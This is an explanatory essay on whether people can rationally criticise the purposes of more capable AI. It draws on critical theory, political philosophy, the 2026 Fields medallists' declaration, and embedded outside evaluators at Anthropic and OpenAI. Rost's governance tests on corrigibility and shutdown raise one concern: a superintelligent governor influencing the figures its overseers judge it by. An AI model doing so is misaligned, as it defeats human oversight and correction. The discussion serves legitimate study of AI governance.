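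The townspeople can pass the test. Their principle might be that a decision should take account of what the people affected would rather put up with, and anyone could adopt that. Their objection mentions their preferences, but it doesn't rest on feeling as the man's belief does, because anyone can check how much water they would lose and ask them how much they would mind.

A defender of the machine could answer Kant's warning with his own belief that all rational beings share the same reason. People who follow a machine that has more of it would then be following their own law, only better applied. This argument is convincing for arithmetic. Someone who accepts a calculator's answer isn't submitting to an outside authority, because she accepts the rules of addition herself. But if the machine recommends a purpose without giving a principle that people could consider adopting, they can't tell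 whether it is applying their law or a different one.

Kant also distinguished between private and public uses of reason. A civil servant reasons privately when he works out how best to carry out his orders, because the state has already decided what the orders are for. He reasons publicly when he addresses the world at large and asks whether the orders are any good. A machine that looks for the safest way to run a reservoir is like the civil servant carrying out his orders, and its brilliance does not show that its orders were good.

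### Reason that is silent about ends

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), the German philosopher Max Horkheimer argued that modern societies had come to see reason as only a way of finding efficient means to ends that people take more or less for granted. Reasoning of this kind later became known as *instrumental reason*. He complained that people who think reason can do nothing else must regard the statement that freedom is better than oppression as no more rational than the statement that red is more beautiful than blue.

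The Scottish philosopher David Hume had accepted something like this two centuries earlier. In his view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Kant disagreed about morality but agreed that reasoning about means is a matter of consistency. Anyone who really wants an end must also want the means it requires, but someone who dislikes the means can be consistent by giving up the end. If removing all risk of a flood requires closing the reservoir, the townspeople can rationally decide to accept some risk.

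The machine's estimate isn't enough to decide whether to close the reservoir. With a 2% chance of failure, closing it is worthwhile only if a flood would be more than 50 times as bad as rationing. Two people can accept everything the machine predicts and still disagree, because someone who thinks a flood would be 100 times as bad should want to close the reservoir, while someone who thinks it would be 20 times as bad should want to keep it open.

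The charge of irrationalism faces a problem whether or not Hume was right. If he was, reason can't determine ultimate ends, so the machine's superior reasoning gives it no advantage there, and the townspeople aren't being irrational when they disagree with it. If he was wrong, people can reason about ends, and the townspeople may have been doing so. Anyone making the charge must therefore claim that people can reason about ends and that the machine does it better.

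Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno went further in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote in American exile during the Second World War. They argued that instrumental reason becomes irrational, roughly as follows:

1. Enlightenment set out to free people from fear by replacing myths with knowledge.
2. It came to count as knowledge only what people could calculate and use.
3. By that standard, ideas such as justice and happiness look like myths too.
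4. Once people have discarded these ideas, they can no longer say what their control over nature is for, so control becomes its own purpose.
5. They then accept the system they have built as if it were fate, much as their ancestors accepted the gods.

Horkheimer and Adorno's main illustration comes from Homer. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The plan works, but he can't act on what he hears, and the rowers can't hear it. Horkheimer and Adorno took the story as a picture of people who master nature by suppressing the desires that mastery was supposed to satisfy.

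The fourth step is the weakest. People who can't prove that happiness matters still pursue it, and they have used calculation to make vaccines as well as bombs. What Horkheimer and Adorno describe is better seen as a danger than as something that must happen. Ilyenkov's thinking ear, which keeps improving when there is nothing left to hear, is an example of what they feared.

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, made a more general objection in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). If all reason is only an instrument of domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and nobody has grounds to believe it. He called this a *performative contradiction*, in which asserting a claim conflicts with the claim itself, as when a person says aloud, "I am not speaking."

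Adorno knew about the difficulty and thought that philosophy had to work within it. One could also defend him on the grounds that a critic may use a system's own standards against it. An accountant can use a company's books to show that they don't add up, without first proving that they are reliable. Similarly, Horkheimer and Adorno could show that the Enlightenment failed to deliver the freedom it promised. But the accountant has to trust arithmetic, and Horkheimer and Adorno have to trust at least the reasoning they use to compare the promise with the result. Their criticism still works if it is aimed at a society that reasons only about means, but not if it is aimed at reason itself.

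Likewise, someone who criticises a machine can still try to persuade others that it calculated the wrong thing. But a townsperson who says that all calculation is oppression has given up the means of persuading anybody, including the people who agree with her about the dam.

Habermas instead looked for reason in how people try to reach agreement. An official who orders a town to give up its reservoir implicitly claims that his account of the facts is true and that the order is justified. The townspeople can challenge either claim and ask for reasons. On this view, disputing a purpose is an ordinary use of reason. But agreement may result from pressure or manipulation, and a very persuasive machine might get people to agree to almost anything. Habermas meant agreement that people would reach without either, but they can't always tell whether they are being pressured or manipulated.

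### Rouvroy on signals

Habermas assumed that someone makes a claim that others can challenge. The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy argues that many automated systems make no such claims. *The end(s) of critique* (Rouvroy, 2013) is about data mining and profiling, which use statistical patterns in records of people's behaviour to predict what they will do. She says the accuracy of these predictions is not her main concern.

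Her argument begins by distinguishing signs, which have a meaning that people can interpret and dispute, from signals, which only trigger a response. If a police officer says that a traveller looks nervous, the traveller can reply that he is afraid of flying. But if a profiling system combines thousands of data points into a score and a gate stays shut, nobody has said anything about him that he could deny.

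Rouvroy contrasts data mining with ordinary statistics. When officials rank hospitals, they have to agree on what to measure, and hospitals can object that the measure is unfair. Data mining can start without a hypothesis and look for any correlation that works. It also treats whatever happens next as more data for refining the profile, so events never count as an independent test of the system.

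Predictions are even harder to test when a system prevents what it predicts. If it stops 1,000 travellers because it predicts they will commit crimes, and none does, it may have prevented anywhere from zero to 1,000 crimes. Rouvroy concludes that this form of government "eradicates the conditions of critique", and that even complete transparency wouldn't restore them, because there would be no time or place to object.

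She is right that people often have no chance to object, but that doesn't mean there is nothing to object to. Somebody decided what to record, what to predict and what a high score should lead to, and each of those decisions has a purpose. Officials can also test a preventive system if they are willing to interfere with it. If they let a random 100 of the 1,000 travellers go and three of them committed crimes, they could estimate that about 3% of the predictions were right. They could drain and inspect doubtful dams, since leaving them full to see which ones burst would be too dangerous.

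Rouvroy might reply that this supports her. Her remedy is the law, and she defends its slowness. A trial interrupts the system, makes people appear in person and lets them give an account of what they did. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The judges could rule that the law behind SyRI violated the right to a private life without showing that the system's predictions were wrong. They objected that outsiders could not adequately check how it worked.

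The case fits a weaker version of her argument, that automated systems can remove occasions for criticism unless people deliberately create them. Newer systems also differ from those she described, since people can ask a language model to justify its answers in words. The reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer, but people can still judge whether they are good.

### Parisi against the retreat to intuition

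Luciana Parisi agrees that automated systems no longer depend on humans understanding them, but she thinks critics have misunderstood these systems. *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable* (Parisi, 2015) starts from share trading, where programs react to one another in thousandths of a second, while a human needs about a second to notice danger. Critical theorists tend to describe such programs as mechanical and to look for real thought in intuition and feeling. Parisi argues that this response no longer works. She suggests that automation is giving rise to a "purposeless and impersonal mode of thought", which is neither a poor copy of human reason nor a mere tool of capitalism.

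Her main evidence is a number called Omega, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined. It is the probability that a computer program will eventually stop, instead of running for ever, if someone writes it by tossing a coin for each 0 or 1 until the program is complete. If the only programs that stopped were 10 and 110, Omega would be 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8. On a general-purpose computer, infinitely many programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. So Omega has an exact value, but no program can calculate it to arbitrary accuracy.

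Parisi takes this to mean that randomness is present in all computation, that the output of a process always exceeds its input, and that programs can therefore change their original rules and goals. This doesn't follow. A program that adds 2 and 2 gets 4 every time. A short program can print a million digits of pi, but in Chaitin's theory those digits contain hardly any more information than the program, because the program is enough to reproduce them. Omega limits what any program, even a superior machine's, can compute, but it doesn't give the program new purposes.

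However, her conclusion about intuition doesn't depend on Omega. AlphaZero found chess ideas that nobody had programmed into it, and grandmasters had to study them. A critic who says only that humans have intuition and machines follow rules has given no reason to think the machine is wrong, and may be mistaken about what rules can produce.

Calling automated thought "purposeless" creates more difficulty for the machine's defenders than for its critics. If automated thought has no purpose, it can't be a better judge of purposes than people are, and its users remain answerable for what they use it to do. But towards the end of the essay, Parisi says that automated thought can express ends that differ from those of organic thought. If so, people can ask whether those ends are worth pursuing, and they need more than intuition to answer.

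Trading provides an example of such criticism. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in a crash that automated trading had made worse. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly fell from about $40 to one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Markets are supposed to give some idea of what companies are worth, and people did not have to follow the programs' steps in real time to see that a price of one cent failed to do this. Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause in trading whenever the price of a major share moved by 10% within five minutes, which gave people the kind of interruption that Rouvroy wanted.

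### Whether a superior mind would know what is worth pursuing

In discussions of AI, the best-known version of the separation between means and ends is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* (2012). According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a chess program can become much stronger without getting better at deciding whether chess is worth playing.

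The thesis is about what is possible. It leaves room for the argument that a machine which thinks much better than people would in fact be a better judge of ends:

1. Some purposes are more worth pursuing than others, and people can be wrong about which.
2. Careful thought and better information improve people's judgements about purposes.
3. The machine thinks more carefully than any human and has better information.
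4. So it is probably a better judge of purposes than any human.

This is a serious argument, since most people now think that defenders of slavery were wrong about what mattered, not just about how to get it. What people know about means also affects their ends in everyday life. The townspeople may change their minds about rationing if the machine accurately describes what it was like in other towns.

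The second premise is only partly true, though. Aristotle was one of the most intelligent people of his time and thought well about many subjects, yet he defended slavery, which suited people of his class. A machine trained to please its makers might have a similar blind spot, and more intelligence might just help it defend its mistaken view more skilfully.

The third premise is also hard to establish for purposes. Inspectors can open up a dam to see whether the machine was right about it, but no such inspection would show whether a purpose was worth pursuing. One possible substitute is to check whether people later regret their decisions. If the machine could predict with 90% accuracy which decisions towns would regret ten years later, and the towns themselves were right only 60% of the time, a town would be foolish to ignore the machine. But people can come to accept bad situations, and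 a machine that influenced their opinions during those ten years could make its own predictions come true.

The machine could instead give its reasons. Opponents of slavery did this when they published the testimony of formerly enslaved people and asked readers whether they would accept such treatment themselves. If the machine persuaded people this way, they would be judging its arguments and could reject the bad ones.

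People may have grounds to listen to the machine even if it gives no reasons. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009) imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people find this odd, because Eleanor has a moral belief but no idea what is wrong with eating meat. Still, it would be sensible for her to stop eating meat while she thinks about it. If the machine had already persuaded people with good arguments on 50 moral questions, they would have some reason to trust it on the next one before they heard the argument.

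A critic who then rejected the machine's view without an argument of her own might be going against the stronger evidence, as the engineer did when she trusted her own opinion of the dam. That is a different fault from irrationalism. If the critic could explain why the machine's purpose seemed wrong and what would change her mind, she would still be giving reasons that others could assess.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

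In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, criticised the purpose of work whose results they accepted. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). Within five days, the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures.

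The medallists agree that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to AI companies' use of such problems as a benchmark. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new understanding, because people needed new ideas to do it and then spent years explaining and simplifying them.
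3. AI companies can now announce solutions in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new ideas or written them up properly.
4. So the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure of progress towards the goal.
5. Pursuing that number may even damage understanding, because students develop their skills by working on problems, and ideas survive only if people pass them on.

The fourth step is an instance of what economists call *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In an invented example, mathematicians solve ten major problems in a decade and turn all ten solutions into textbook chapters. In the next decade, machines solve 1,000, and people again absorb only ten of the solutions. The number of problems solved per decade has risen a hundredfold, but people's understanding has grown no faster.

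None of these steps requires finding an error in a machine's proof or being better at proving theorems. Several are claims that others can investigate, such as whether students learn less when a machine solves a problem first, so the medallists are not just appealing to feeling. They direct their criticism at the companies and "the humans in control of this new technology", and they don't suggest that the machines have purposes of their own.

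The first premise is the most controversial. It was already familiar from the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), by Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who co-wrote the declaration, also describes human understanding as the primary goal. But *mathematics is not rational really*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner, says there is "nothing rational" about the kind of ethical foundations that motivate the declaration, since very logical people have designed political systems on opposite ones.

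Criticising a machine's purposes means abandoning reason if "rational" means provable by logic alone. But logic alone can't prove that companies should solve as many problems as possible either, so a machine's skill at proofs doesn't settle the disagreement. People can still compare that aim with a rival one, ask what each would lead to, and see whether its supporters can defend it consistently.

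Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, refused to sign the declaration because he rejects the first premise as a claim about all mathematicians. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who want understanding and solve problems to get it, to people who want to solve problems and seek understanding as a means. He doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, the declaration represents one reasonable purpose among several, and people who mainly want answers may have less to complain about.

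Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the differences between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He noticed that *n*th powers always end in a constant row, with the value *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He would not have discovered this if a machine had given him the proof. His attempt failed, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he later studied it properly.

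*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. He compares AI to satellite navigation, saying that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge and nobody mourns that a device now does it.

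The comparison assumes that a proof nobody understands can give mathematicians what they want, which the medallists deny. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and they can find that out with satellite navigation. But if mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, a proof that none of them understands doesn't help them do that. Nguyen is more convincing when he says that nobody has to understand everything, although somebody still has to do the understanding. A mathematician can use a machine-checked theorem as a tool and save her effort for the ideas she cares about, as she already does with theorems proved by people.

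The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan of LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point but blames mathematicians as well. Universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, so it seems strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently. Collas (2026) similarly argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the field had mistaken the residue of its work for the product before anyone trained a model. This may embarrass the medallists, but it doesn't refute them, since counting results could be a poor way to judge both AI companies and universities.

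Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while other limits remain. This suggests that the medallists could be satisfied if AI systems helped people understand mathematics as fast as the systems solved it. Researchers could test whether this is happening by giving one group of graduate students a machine's explanation of a new theorem and another group only the proof, then setting both groups related problems a month later.

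In *If math is more than proof*, the YouTube educator Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes a new target for academic credit, *motivated explanations*, which show how someone might have thought of an idea. Unlike a proof, which can begin with an unexplained definition, a motivated explanation introduces the definition only after readers have seen the problem it solves. It may also start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson admits that no program will ever be able to check such explanations as Lean checks proofs, but he thinks people can usually tell whether each new idea has a clear origin. His proxy could fail too. If universities rewarded motivated explanations, people and machines might learn to write ones that only felt enlightening, so someone would still need to test what readers could do afterwards.

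The medallists have already conceded that AI can solve problems, so pointing to more solved problems would not answer their criticism. A better reply would be that faster solutions bring benefits, such as new medicines, that are worth some loss of understanding. A superior machine might be the first to work out how large those benefits are. Even then, mathematicians could ask how it had reached its estimate, and whether people might have both the medicines and the understanding if the companies changed their approach.

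## Who has standing to criticise and to be answered

When 25 Fields medallists complain about AI companies, newspapers report it and the companies take notice. Most people who object to a machine's decision are less well known. If the machine also judges better than they do, officials may see no point in replying. Whether officials owe them a reply is a question of standing, the entitlement to raise a criticism and have it answered.

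Having standing is different from being right and from being justified. Suppose the reservoir machine recommends closure, and the dam is unsafe. A shopkeeper in the town objects because her parents always said the dam would outlast them all. She is wrong and her reason is bad, but she faces ten years of water rationing, so she can reasonably ask the officials why they are closing the reservoir and expect a reply. A tourist who guesses that the dam is unsafe is right, but he has no good reason for his belief and no particular claim on the officials' time. An engineer abroad who has studied the gauge readings may have excellent grounds for thinking the dam is sound and still be wrong.

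Steps 3 to 5 of the six-step argument are about whether a critic is justified. Even if they prove that the shopkeeper's belief is irrational, it doesn't follow that the officials may ignore her.

The standing of the person who gives a reason does not make the reason better or worse. A contractor who knowingly fitted a faulty gauge has no standing to complain about lax safety, but if he says the gauge is faulty, somebody should check it.

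To answer an objection, someone with the power to change the decision must at least consider it and give a reason for accepting or rejecting it. The officials can do this without understanding the machine's reasoning, because they chose to act on its verdict and can explain that choice.

### Where standing comes from

One reason people have standing to criticise is that they know things about their own lives. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It often took a person's income for the year from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months out of work and on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. They knew this was false, but they had to prove it, sometimes with payslips that were years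 old. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

Robodebt used crude arithmetic, and a superior machine would not make that mistake. This ground will also weaken as machines get access to more records. A machine with someone's bank statements may identify when they were out of work more accurately than they can from memory. It might even predict whether the shopkeeper would choose rationing over a 2% risk of flood. But she could still want to make the choice herself, just as an election is still necessary when a forecast of how people will vote is correct.

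Another ground for standing is being subject to the decision. This doesn't depend on knowing anything, so even a baby in the town has standing, although somebody else must speak for the baby. It is hard to decide how far this standing should extend. If closing the reservoir makes vegetables slightly more expensive across the country, millions of people are affected, and the officials can't reply to each of them. The officials seem to owe more of an answer to people who stand to lose more, and especially to those they will force to comply.

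The German philosopher Rainer Forst offers a more general basis for standing. He thinks every person has a basic right to justification, so nobody may impose rules on others without reasons that they could not reasonably reject. Officials who tell a town to give up its water because the dam is unsafe are giving a reason, which treats the townspeople as people who can weigh reasons and therefore reply to them. A farmer moving sheep off a flood plain gives them no explanation and expects no objections. On this view, the engineer abroad also has some claim to an answer, though a weaker one than the shopkeeper's.

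### Discounting people because they are human

Officials may listen to a critic and still give what she says too little weight. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes *testimonial injustice*, in which prejudice about a speaker's social identity leads a hearer to believe her less than he should. In one of Fricker's examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

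Fricker doesn't count every low opinion of a speaker as an injustice, because misleading evidence can cause an honest mistake. Prejudice, in her account, resists evidence against it.

Suppose an official gives little weight to an engineer's opinion of a dam because she is human. If she is right in only 11% of her disagreements with the machine, as in the original reservoir case, his discounting is accurate. It also isn't prejudiced, provided he would give her opinion more weight if her record improved.

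The official would go wrong if he applied the same discount to something the record doesn't measure. Muddy water leaking from a dam can be a sign that the water is carrying away soil from inside it. Suppose that the machine is right about 99% of the dams it rates as safe, and that residents report muddy water at 30% of the dams it has wrongly rated as safe but at only 0.1% of the others. Among 100,000 dams that the machine rates as safe, residents would report muddy water at 300 unsafe dams and 99 sound ones. So when a resident reports muddy water, the chance that the machine is wrong is 75%. If the official treated her report as one more human opinion about dams, of the kind that is right 80% of the time, he would put the chance below 4%, which would be unjust to her and might leave the town to be flooded.

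Officials who never follow up humans' objections will never find out that they are discounting those objections too much. Each year, they could investigate a random sample of 100 objections they had dismissed. If they expected four to be correct but found 20, they would know they had been too dismissive.

Fricker's account doesn't fit this case perfectly, because she was mainly concerned with prejudices that affect a group in many parts of life and keep it weak. Humans as a whole are not such a group, and the official is human himself. But he would probably find it easier to ignore the shopkeeper than the engineer, and then he would be acting on the familiar prejudices, even if they were called something else.

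### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objects to rule by those who know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better which ones they are, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. Similarly, a surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but she can't perform it against the patient's will. Danaher applied Estlund's worry to algorithms.

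Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. Well-educated rulers, for instance, might have biases that outweigh the benefits of their education. Such disagreement is a weak objection to the reservoir machine's verdicts on dams, because its record is hard to dispute. It's a much stronger objection to letting the machine decide how many years of rationing are worth enduring to avoid a flood, since nobody has a comparable record in judging that.

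Estlund doesn't think authority always requires consent. In one example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, and Estlund concludes that the order binds the passenger even if he does. If the dam might burst tonight, officials could have the authority to evacuate the town on the machine's advice, but that wouldn't give them authority over the town's water supply for the next ten years.

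The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used, as with a slave who has a kind master. By this standard, a machine that always decided well would still dominate a town that had no way to contest its decisions. Pettit's test for an unwelcome decision is whether the people who lose can put it down to tough luck rather than to a hostile will or somebody else's privileges. The shopkeeper can do that more easily if the officials have heard her objection and told her why they rejected it.

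### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent governor could meet demands like these. He considers the case most favourable to such a governor. The system has one limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers, and humans can suspend or abolish the system and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes the system is at least trying to do its job.

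Rost applies six tests, first to a human institution or an existing tool and then to this governor. He considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them.

| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the superintelligent governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the justification for its power? | Risk scores in American sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
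| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can humans correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
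| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist no matter how people built the system and would get worse as the gap in ability widened.

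Subsidiarity fails because a governor that does its job well will tend to acquire more jobs. Legislatures may hand them over willingly, or the governor may step in during a crisis and get approval afterwards. The boundaries of its job will also be vague. Resilience fails because so much depends on one system. Rost thinks independent courts could enforce those boundaries and several systems with different goals could check one another.

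His example of subsidiarity also illustrates standing well. If enough national parliaments object to a draft EU law on the grounds that countries should handle the matter themselves, the European Commission must review the draft but can keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft about the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because governments did not support it, not because the parliaments were right.

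The two remaining structural failures are harder. Rost takes the test of legitimacy from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that governments must be able to justify their power with reasons that citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes between reasoning that people can't read because they lack the tools, which research may fix, and reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access to it. He expects a superintelligent governor's reasoning to be the second kind, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that humans can't. Nobody has worked out what would count as a justification to people who can't follow it. Similarly, Pettit's theory requires that people can control those who govern them by contesting their decisions, but he didn't have to say what this means when the challenger is hopelessly outmatched.

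Rost also argues that the safeguards would fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature that understands inflation and can replace the governor. If three safeguards each catch 80% of abuses and work independently, fewer than 1% of abuses escape all three. But if all three depend on the same overseers being able to judge what the institution is doing, they may miss the same abuses, and as many as 20% could escape.

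Rost himself raises the objection that he took his tests from democratic theory, so a governor nobody can understand was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. This isn't fully convincing, because a handwriting test would give varied results for schoolchildren and still be a bad way to assess a calculator. More convincingly, he also suggests asking, for each failure, whether it reveals a fault in the governor or a limitation of the theory.

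Rost probably overstates the failure of legitimacy. A governor might discover a policy by incomprehensible means and then defend it with evidence that people can check, as they could check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This would not work for some policies, particularly those whose effects take decades to appear. Rost also considers judging the governor by its record, as Raz's theory would allow, but warns that a system much cleverer than its overseers could influence the figures they judge it by.

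His point about domination is harder to answer. Humans might keep control of an off switch without being clever, but Wiener worried that they would not know in time when to use it.

### Whether a right to an answer is worth having

*Rational Opacity*, an essay by United Nations University's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes someone who is refused a loan, a benefit or parole by a system whose decision nobody can explain. Marwala thinks this person has no meaningful way to appeal, and that when a system makes millions of decisions a day, ordinary methods of contesting them are "largely illusory". He wants governments to audit such systems and make them answerable. A sceptic could use the same facts to argue that the right to contest a decision one can't follow is empty, and that appeals waste everyone's time.

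The right to criticise and be answered is useful as long as people can dispute something other than the machine's reasoning. The people Robodebt pursued could know they had been out of work without following its reasoning. The shopkeeper can ask whether anyone counted the cost of rationing. Still, an appeal system can become a formality. One way to check would be to add 50 mock cases containing known mistakes without telling the reviewers, then count how many they catch.

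A more serious objection is that the right could do harm. The American philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decisions from those who hold power over them, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. People living below an unsafe dam could complain that their neighbours' appeal had put them in danger.

Suppose the machine orders 1,000 closures, of which 950 are correct, and a panel that is right 70% of the time cancels every order it disagrees with. The panel would be wrong in 89% of those disagreements, as the engineer would be on her own, so Brennan's complaint would be fair. But the shopkeeper has a right to an answer, and the panel could give her one without replacing the machine's judgement with its own. It could cancel an order only when new evidence, such as a core sample from the dam, counted against it. If that evidence exposed half of the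 mistaken orders and wrongly counted against one correct order in 1,000, the panel would cancel 25 mistaken orders and about one correct one.

Delay can also do harm. If the reservoirs stay full during hearings that each take a month, and an unsafe dam has a 0.2% chance of failing in any month, about two of the 950 unsafe dams will fail before the hearings are over. The officials should lower the water before holding the hearings.

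The US Supreme Court has made a similar distinction. In 1970 it ruled that officials must hold a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments, since that person might have nothing else to live on. In 1976 it let officials stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, partly because people don't have to be poor to receive those benefits.

### The right to an explanation in European law

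Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

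This is less than a right to be answered, because the organisation doesn't have to reconsider anything. It also wouldn't help the shopkeeper, since Article 86 exempts critical infrastructure, which includes safety systems for the water supply.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. The right depends on that classification, so it will probably be of little use before then.

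The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest some decisions that computers make without human involvement. In 2025 the EU's highest court considered a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that a complicated formula would not be a good enough explanation, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Someone can use an explanation like that to look for a mistake, even if nobody could explain the whole calculation.

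### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside researchers examine their work from the inside. These researchers have much better access than the public, but they have it by agreement with the companies they are assessing.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has "employee-like access" at Anthropic and publishes its own results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can make METR's six-person team remove certain sensitive findings.

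OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and to remove confidential information. The company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, in principles that Constantin (2026) described in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

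The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, looks more like contract work.

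Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce can read models' raw written reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI has not released, but it can't publish results about unreleased models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, and it can bring complaints to that committee.

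Transluce doesn't consider this comparable to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees often know things that an outsider hasn't asked about. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

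These agreements mostly cover what assessors can see and publish, and contain less about how a company must respond to unfavourable findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could address that concern by promising to publish a reply to each finding within a month, with its reasons for acting or not acting.

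*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first major report from Anthropic, shows how much readers may have to take on trust. The evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

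A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. The report found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

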